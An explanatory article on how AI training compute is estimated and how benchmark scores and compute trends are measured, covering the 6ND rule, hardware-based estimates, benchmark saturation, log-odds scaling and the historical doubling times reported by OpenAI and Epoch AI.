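# Training Compute, Benchmark Trends and the Measurement of Frontier AI Capability

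## What are training compute, benchmarks and the frontier?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Forecasters plot training compute and benchmark scores over time to track how much compute developers use for their leading models and how capable those models are, as far as tests can measure it.

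Training compute and benchmark scores have both risen steeply. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute among the five largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

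One question is whether anyone can predict how far benchmark scores will rise if a developer uses ten times as much training compute. A separate question is whether the scores measure capability, in the sense that a model with a higher score would also do better at work outside the test. The answers can differ, because scores might follow compute closely on a test that has little to do with useful work, and a very good test might register gains that came entirely from better methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the distance between test performance and real-world usefulness or risk.

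### How developers train and use a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters (most of them also known as weights) and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is noise. Developers then feed the network examples, and an algorithm compares each output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model usually trains first on predicting the next fragment of a text. Every adjustment takes arithmetic across the network, and training runs over billions or trillions of examples.

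Developers train a model in two phases. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. A developer may fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on a chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, or may use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Human raters sometimes judge the outputs, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers.

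Inference is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. Reasoning models use much more of it than earlier models did because their training, largely by reinforcement learning, leads them to work through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a chart in which o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored higher on a difficult mathematics test with more reinforcement learning and also with more inference compute. This complicates measurement, because a model with a single figure for training compute can have several scores, depending on how much inference compute the tester uses. The software around the model, such as tools for searching the web or running code, can also change the score.

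### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPS means floating-point operations per second and measures hardware speed, so the two units differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, distinguish the two and complain that many papers do not.

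Multiplying a chip's speed by its running time gives the amount of compute it performs. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, a unit that some older papers call a "petaflop/s-day". According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025. That much compute would take one such chip about 3,200 years, or 100,000 of them running at full speed less than two weeks.

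Counting training compute requires conventions. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group's guide to filling in its database of models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP and makes no adjustment for numerical precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. The database's main figure covers pre-training, including that of any earlier model the developer built on, while fine-tuning has a separate column. Training compute in this sense also excludes the experiments and abandoned runs before the final run and all inference after it.

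In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez gave two reasons for tracking the compute used to train a single model. First, they judged that it was more likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre. Second, compute is "unusually quantifiable", whereas the other two drivers of progress, data and better algorithms, are hard to track. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, likewise call compute a "quantifiable proxy" for progress. The first reason is a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine. The second is that compute is convenient to measure, and a forecaster who forgets this will credit compute with gains that came from data or algorithms.

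### The arithmetic of exponential trends

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On an ordinary chart, such growth looks almost flat at first and then nearly vertical. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, as from 10^20 to 10^21. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. Each factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so a 10,000-fold increase is four OOMs.

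Sources quote the same growth rate in three forms, and it helps to be able to move between them. Let g be the factor by which compute grows in a year. After t years it has grown by g^t, and it has doubled when g^t = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives t = ln 2 / ln g, in years. In months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Epoch AI currently puts growth for leading language models at 5 times a year, which gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. Conversely, a doubling time of d months gives an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/d). OpenAI reported a doubling time of 3.4 months for the years after 2012, which makes g = 2^3.53, or about 11.5 times a year. OpenAI described this growth as "roughly a factor of 10". The slope in OOMs a year is the base-ten logarithm of g.

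| Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 0.30 | 64 times |
| 5.2 months | 5 times | 0.70 | about 16,000 times |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 1.06 | about 2.4 million times |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large gaps. From the same starting point, trends with doubling times of 5.2 and 3.4 months differ by a factor of about 150 after six years. Rounding can also mislead. Sevilla and colleagues list one trend as 0.6 orders of magnitude a year with a doubling time of 5.7 months, although a slope of exactly 0.6 would mean 6.0 months. The two figures are consistent because a slope rounded to 0.6 covers growth of anything from about 3.5 to 4.5 times a year.

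### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. Two well-known benchmarks are MMLU, which has exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Because the tasks stay fixed, researchers can compare models from different years on one scale. The drawbacks of fixed tasks are that questions or answers may end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, and that the leading models eventually get nearly every task right.

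That second condition is called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when statistics cannot reliably separate the top models and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first requirement is met, the paper calls it stagnation. For example, five models may all score around 20% on a very hard test, then separate as soon as someone finds a better training method. A benchmark on which the top models beat the human average is not necessarily saturated, because their scores can still differ clearly from each other.

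Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would commonly produce. If the result is R, their index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The standard error depends on the number of questions, but they make the debatable choice to use the square root of that number instead, to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating the comparison.

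Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%. With the square root, 20, as the sample size, the standard error is 7.8 percentage points and the index is 0.86, which counts as "high" saturation. With the full 400, the standard error is 1.7 points and the index is 0.05, or "low" saturation. Across the 60 benchmarks in the study, the two settings produced similar rankings (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for judging whether any one of them is saturated. It also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a tight cluster of scores at 20% can produce as high a value as one at 95%, and readers have to look at the scores themselves to tell stagnation from saturation.

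### Bounded scores and the log-odds

Benchmark scores given as percentages cannot exceed 100, so they cannot keep rising in a straight line as training compute, which has no upper limit in principle, grows exponentially. Researchers commonly expect scores to follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, rising slowly while a test is far too hard, quickly through the middle, and slowly again near the top. Epoch AI fits sigmoids when it relates benchmark scores to training compute. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error or score to its compute, size or data.

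In its simplest form the sigmoid is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where p is the score as a fraction and x can be any number at all. Solving for x gives the inverse:

x = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer, so x is the log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 88% has log-odds of 2.

Imagine a test on which every tenfold increase in training compute adds exactly 2 to the log-odds, starting from a model that scores 12%.

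| Training compute | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −2 | 12% | – |
| 10 units | 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 100 units | 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 1,000 units | 4 | 98% | 10 |

By construction, progress does not slow between the third row and the fourth. Someone who looked only at the percentages would still report that it had stalled, and someone who extrapolated from the first three percentages might have forecast a score of 126%. The trend is a straight line in log-odds, which is why many analyses of benchmarks use log-odds or a similar scale.

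Converting scores to log-odds has limits. On a test with four answer choices per question, blind guessing earns 25%, so an analyst first has to rescale the scores to treat 25% as zero. Near the top of the scale, small chance differences in score also produce large changes in log-odds. On a test of 400 questions, four more right answers raise the log-odds by 0.04 if the model started at 200 and by 0.70 if it started at 392. The conversion can straighten the curve, but it cannot recover information lost when a test saturates.

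### Three meanings of "frontier"

Writers on AI use "frontier" for the leading models at a given time, and they rank the leaders in different ways.

Some definitions of the frontier rank models by training compute. Epoch AI's database calls a model a frontier model if it was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, though the group's trends dashboard uses the top five. The compute needed to qualify rises over time. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 5 times a year, today's largest run would be a fifth the size of the largest run a year from now. Epoch AI's separate category of large-scale models has a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Its wider category of "notable" models includes models of any size that are highly cited, set a record, are widely used or have historical importance.

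Others rank models by measured capability. Epoch AI itself does so when it uses the ECI to compare models that anyone can download with the "frontier closed models" that companies keep on their own servers. The two rankings can differ. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks.

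"Frontier" can also mean the best model in existence, released or not. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had put on sale. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Outsiders cannot test such models or look up their training compute. A chart of released models therefore gives a lower bound on the best capability that exists at any date, and only the developers can know how far the bound is below the actual level.

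## How is a model's training compute estimated?

Developers often leave the FLOP count out of their papers, so many points on a chart of training compute are estimates by outsiders. According to *Records*, the guide to Epoch AI's database, 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%) have a training compute figure. Analysts have two standard methods, both of which Amodei and Hernandez used at OpenAI in 2018. One counts the arithmetic operations that the model's design requires, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. When a developer discloses too little for either, Epoch AI can infer compute from benchmark scores, but using those estimates to study how compute affects the same scores is circular.

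### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running total. This calculation, called the forward pass, takes 2 FLOP per parameter, one for the multiplication and one for the addition.

In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why it costs twice as much. Each layer needs one calculation of how the error depends on its weights and another of how the error depends on its inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6. For a model with N parameters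 that trains on D tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived this rule for the transformer, the standard network design for language models. If the model reads the same text twice, each token counts twice.

OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives 3.14 × 10^23 because it uses the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters.

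The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases the rest of the compute by a fraction n / (12d), where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is the network's width, or how many numbers represent each token. With 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, the increase is about 5%. It is larger for longer texts, though developers can limit it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2% of total compute for a model that compares tokens only within the same document.

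The error can be larger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, because only those active parameters count. EngGPT2, a model from the Italian company Engineering Group, has 16 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token, so using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute more than fivefold. Reinforcement learning needs a different formula because the model also generates the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses 8 FLOP per parameter per generated token in the simplest case.

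### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the chip maker's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

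Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, disclose everything the formula needs for the model's pre-training:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips × time | 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips |
| Seconds in an hour | 3,600 |
| Peak speed per chip | 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 21% |
| Product | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP |

Counting operations gives 6 × 3 billion × 2.5 trillion, or 4.5 × 10^22, about a fifth less. Rounding the active parameters down to 3 billion explains some of the gap. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but had to assume a utilisation of 30–50% would have estimated 7.9 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^23, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times too high. Outsiders usually don't know the utilisation, since Epoch AI has this measure of it for only 63 models, or 2% of the database.

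The number format is another source of error, because chips do 16-bit arithmetic much faster than 32-bit. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one chip, but didn't specify the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that these missing details alone could change the compute figure by a factor of four.

The two methods give similar estimates for well-documented models. In Epoch AI's worked example, Meta's Llama 2-70B, the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and operation counting gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Across the few models Epoch AI compared, the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. Epoch AI recommends operation counting where both methods are possible, because hardware utilisation is hard to guess.

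The operation-count and hardware estimates can agree just because one was derived from the other. Developers usually calculate utilisation by dividing an operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 6 FLOP per active parameter per token and reports utilisation of 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Multiplying such a figure by the number of chips, the training time and the peak speed gives back the original operation count, so the hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation figure was not derived from that count.

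### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

If a developer keeps the parameters, tokens, chips and training time secret, neither method works on disclosed facts alone. Epoch AI then estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a sigmoid relating score to training compute, using models for which both are known, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. It checks that the estimates stay similar when it leaves some scores out, and combines them with what it knows about the developer's hardware.

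On the imaginary test in the previous section, where each tenfold increase in compute added 2 to the log-odds, a score of 73% would imply about 31 units of compute. Near the middle of that curve, one more percentage point raises the estimate by 5%. Going from 97% to 98% raises it by about 60%, so scores on a nearly saturated benchmark are a poor guide to training compute.

The method also assumes that the undisclosed model used compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. If its developer got the same scores with half the compute, the estimate would be twice the true figure. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models that it considered at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. That should reduce the error, but it requires judging the efficiency of a model whose compute outsiders do not know.

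Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, combined two methods. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, described the work in Filan's *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Epoch AI first guessed how many Google chips the training run had used and for how long. It then extrapolated from other models to estimate the compute needed to reach Google's published benchmark results. The two answers were similar, and Epoch AI settled on about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla called this "a guess" that could be off by a factor of five, giving a range of 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

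Such an error matters when the estimate is used to test something else. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* started from GPT-3 and projected forward to Gemini Ultra's release date. Growth of 4 times a year predicted 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of 5 times a year predicted 8 × 10^25. Both figures were close to Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI took as support for the trend. But if that estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, it is compatible with growth of anything from 2.7 to 6.7 times a year.

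### Why imputed compute cannot test the link with scores

Epoch AI infers some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, and it tells users to exclude these estimates when analyzing how benchmark scores relate to compute. These models will sit on or near the fitted curve because their compute figures came from their scores, so including them would make the relationship look stronger without adding any evidence for it. The database lists the estimation method so that users can exclude them.

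A combined estimate like Gemini Ultra's has the same problem to the extent that the scores influenced it. Excluding every such model is the safe choice, but it removes some of the largest models, which forecasters most want to know about.

Imputation can also distort a chart of compute over time. If a company raises its models' scores through better algorithms, imputation may overestimate the compute it used, and the chart will then show the improvement in algorithms as growth in compute.

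Epoch AI labels each estimate by its 90% confidence interval: "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. It gives GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative", because the estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. That range runs from 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's figure, to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

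### What the number leaves out

Developers often train several versions of a model to choose settings such as the number of layers. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run, because papers seldom report the others. Epoch AI also argues that the final run matters most to someone who wants to reproduce the model. Leaving out the other runs, however, makes training compute a poor measure of what the model cost to develop.

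The Swiss Apertus project gives some idea of the gap between the chip time reported for training runs and a project's total. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours for the main run of its 70-billion-parameter model, and notes that the chip-hours exclude failures and downtime. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes continued training of the earlier models, lists about 2 million chip-hours for logged production runs, out of a total project allocation of 9 million. The difference covers post-training, evaluation, experiments, some training phases missing from the log, and time when reserved chips sat idle.

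For companies, the best evidence is financial. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gave each company's spending on compute for research and development (R&D). They estimated the FLOP in the final training runs of each company's released models and converted them to dollars, assuming a price per chip-hour and a level of utilisation. They matched spending to models released about a quarter later and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

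| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went on experiments, generated data and unreleased models. The final runs' shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the company's final-run share to 12.2%. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP was probably higher than their share of the spending. Even so, an analyst who counts only the final run is likely to underestimate a company's whole research effort by a large factor.

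Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Generated training data increasingly complicates operation counting, because a model's 6ND figure omits the compute used to generate its data. A model of N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to generate a token, and a student model of the same size needs 6N to train on it, so generating the data adds about a third to the student's training compute if the developer uses every token once. If the generating model is ten times larger than the student, generation takes more than three times as much compute as training. The student's 6ND figure also omits the compute that trained the larger model, even when the student learns directly from its outputs, a practice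 called distillation.

The figure also excludes compute used for customer inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024, they would have used about a twentieth of the company's total.

The definition of training compute is also somewhat ambiguous about post-training, because Epoch AI's field guide includes fine-tuning and its estimation guide does not. The difference was small when post-training used little compute.

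### How models enter the database

A trend line also depends on which models the analyst plots. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires a model to have a learning component, actual training and reliable documentation. It then counts as notable if it meets any one of several criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training compute cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
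- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark or comparable evidence
- historical significance, or a similar claim to notice in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The cost criterion selects models partly by the quantity the chart is supposed to measure. An expensive model qualifies whatever it achieves, while a cheap one needs citations, users or a record result. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the cost threshold also rises with the highest cost, which could make growth among notable models look faster than growth in the field. Epoch AI's preference for the version of a model family that used the most compute also raises the figures.

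When compute is compared with scores, the performance criterion can make compute look less important to performance than it is. Models trained with little compute rarely qualify if their results are ordinary, so the low-compute models on the chart are unusually good for their compute.

Selection can also bias growth estimates downwards. Sevilla and colleagues required only 1,000 citations for models in their 2022 dataset and used subjective judgement for those from 2020 onwards. They thought their preference for notable models had made doubling times look longer. The largest recent models in their data were growing more slowly than the rest, and adding more small experiments would have shortened the average doubling time. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the period and on which models are missing.

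The database's coverage is also uneven. In June 2026 it had only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones that textbooks and reviews mention, compared with 1,801 language models since 2018. Less prominent new models may take months to appear. Restricting a chart to the top five or ten models by compute avoids most of the notability criteria, but it leaves out any model whose compute no one has estimated.

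### Disclosure up to 2026

The 2020 GPT-3 paper included a table of the parameters, tokens and FLOP of eight models. In his conversation with Filan, Sevilla said that leading companies had become more reluctant to share such details over the previous couple of years, partly because competitors could use them. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asked researchers to publish compute figures routinely, so that others could distinguish gains due to scale from gains due to new algorithms.

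Even developers who let anyone download their models often don't disclose training compute. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 such releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for compute used in the final training run. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, developers started meeting a compute criterion six times and stopped meeting one ten times. OLMo 2 received credit for final training compute but OLMo 3 did not, even though OLMo is one of the more open families.

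The criteria were strict, and some developers who failed them had published chip-hours or a compute budget without enough explanation. Islam and Zaman also found that 37 of the 41 releases disclosed the amount of training data. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, so the 6ND rule still works for most of these models. It does not work for closed models whose developers publish neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data, which include many frontier models.

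## How fast has training compute grown?

Training compute for leading AI models has grown roughly 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, after growing about 1.5 times a year over the previous half-century. Analysts took several years to settle on these figures. Between 2018 and 2022, published doubling times for recent models ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years, mostly because analysts plotted different models over different years.

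### Early estimates

In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI measured the trend using 15 systems. They chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had disclosed enough to estimate it. Their main comparison was between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, using about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much, or roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is just over 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. A doubling every two years would have produced a sixfold increase over the same period.

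Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Before 2012, researchers seldom trained models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which later became the standard chips for AI. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016, large training runs used 10 to 100. New training methods, specialised chips and faster connections between chips then allowed much larger runs. Amodei and Hernandez expected cost to limit this growth eventually. But the hardware for the largest runs still cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

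In 2019 Girish Sastry and others at OpenAI added older results, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. They found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly matching Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. The old papers omitted so many details that Sastry's team aimed only for the right order of magnitude. That is good enough over such a long period, because a tenfold error at one end of a 53-year trend would only change a two-year doubling time to about 1.8 or 2.3 years. The team also noticed that the "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, barely showed in the compute trend.

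Sevilla and colleagues recount that Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's data in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, compute would have grown about 600-fold in the 31 months between the two models. Lyzhov's analysis implied a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020.

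Lyzhov's comparison depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's table of training compute now lists that system at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/500 of GPT-3's figure. If the new number is right and covers the same computation as the old one, growth in training compute did not stall between the two models.

### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement with more data. Their 2022 dataset had 123 "milestone" systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as any earlier collection. They dropped five that used more than two standard deviations less compute than other models from the same years. Models excluded this way often came from relatively new research areas, such as poker and hide-and-seek.

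They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute, a method called log-linear regression. If C is a model's training compute and t its publication date in years, the fitted line is:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t

The regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. The slope b is the growth rate in OOMs a year, so the doubling time is about 3.61 / b months.

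They used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the slopes, drawing 1,000 random samples from their dataset, in which the same model could appear more than once, and fitting a line to each. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, because estimation methods had disagreed by about that much. The last column gives the interval containing the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

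| Trend | Period | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 1.5 times | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
| Regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Large-scale models | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

Sevilla and colleagues called these periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. They argue that its rise began in 2010, because researchers were already training on GPUs by then and several deep networks had achieved highly competitive results. Many people date it to AlexNet in 2012, but starting the trend in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months.

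The Large-Scale Era began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go system. A few large companies began training individual models with far more compute than the existing trend suggested, while training compute for other milestone models kept growing at its previous rate. The Large-Scale Era therefore overlaps with the Deep Learning Era, and a model published in 2019 could belong to either trend.

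Growth in training compute since 2009 was similar in different fields of AI. The doubling time was 6.0 months for vision models and 4.8 months for language models, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. But the data points for game-playing systems were too few (13) and too scattered to establish that their compute had grown.

The paper gives different figures for the same trend in different places, so people who cite it can disagree. For the period before 2010, the doubling time is roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the main table and 18 in the conclusion. The 18 may come from rounding the slope to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before converting it. For large-scale models, the main table gives 9.9 months based on 16 models, while a more detailed table gives 10.7 months based on 19.

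The paper also puts the gap in training compute between large-scale and regular-scale models at 10 to 100 times in its abstract and 100 to 1,000 times in its conclusion. On the fitted lines, the gap shrank from about 1,300 times at the start of 2016 to about 30 times by early 2022, because the regular-scale trend was growing faster.

Sevilla and colleagues wrote in an online summary that training compute grew by a factor of 10 billion after 2010. Doubling every 5.7 months for 12 years gives a factor of only about 40 million. The larger factor probably comes from comparing a small model from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022, which mixes growth over time with the spread between models at any one date.

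The large-scale category was tentative, and Sevilla and colleagues write in their conclusion that they "are not confident in the distinction". They first picked out the exceptional models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that matched their choices. Lower thresholds, which added as many as 12 more models, lengthened the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. This small change shows that the slope is stable once an analyst has split the data, but not that the large models were a separate group.

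### Reconciling the early estimates

Two overlapping trends, one for regular-scale models and one for large-scale models, could explain why Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found such fast growth and Lyzhov found so little. Amodei and Hernandez's trend line started among regular-scale models in 2012 and ended among large-scale models in 2017, so its slope included the jump between the two.

If regular-scale compute doubles every 5.7 months, it grows about 1,500-fold over five years. If large-scale models use 100 times as much compute as regular-scale ones, the total increase from the first regular-scale model to the last large-scale one is about 150,000-fold. A single trend line drawn between those two models would give a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost exactly OpenAI's figure.

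Mixing regular-scale and large-scale models explains only part of the fast growth measured between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months using all 31 of their models from that period and 4.5 months using only the 24 regular-scale ones, so mixing the groups did make growth look faster. But training compute for the seven large-scale models, which date from late 2015 to 2017, doubled every 3.0 months, so compute was also growing faster among the largest models.

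Lyzhov, by contrast, compared two large-scale models, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which left out the jump. But compute grew only 1.5-fold between them in Lyzhov's data, while a doubling time of 9.9 months would have produced a ninefold increase. The two-trend account can explain this difference only if AlphaGo Zero was far above even the large-scale trend.

A simpler possibility is a single trend that slowed down. Across all models, the doubling time lengthened from 3.7 months before the end of 2017 to 4.5 months afterwards, but the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that growth may not have changed. Sevilla and colleagues preferred two trends because OpenAI's fast single trend had failed to predict the largest models after 2017, and because the budgets of the flagship projects seemed to have jumped from earlier levels. One estimate they cited put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million.

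They also suggested why compute growth among the largest models might have slowed after 2016. A global chip shortage lasted from 2020 to 2022, and engineers had trouble splitting very large models across many chips. Budgets may have reached their limits, and companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

### The 2024 update and the current rate

In 2024 Sevilla and Roldán updated the analysis for Epoch AI, with three times as many compute estimates. They replaced the large-scale category with models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released, a rule that requires no judgement about which models are exceptional.

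| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7–4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9–5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Top ten at release, recent trend | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4–12.2 | 3.7 months |
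| Top ten language models, recent trend | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1–7.3 | 5.2 months |

In the update, the overall growth rate for notable models was close to the 2022 result. For models released after February 2022, the central estimate was 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. Two years of data were too few to show whether, after the 2022 result, growth had nearly stopped or accelerated dramatically.

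Language models' training compute grew much faster than that of other models because in 2017 they used far less than game-playing and vision systems. Developers scaled them up quickly until about the time of GPT-3, when they became the largest models of any kind. Their growth then slowed to about the same rate as that of other frontier models. A forecaster who extrapolated the 9.5-fold rate would have wrongly assumed that language models would keep growing as fast as they did while catching up.

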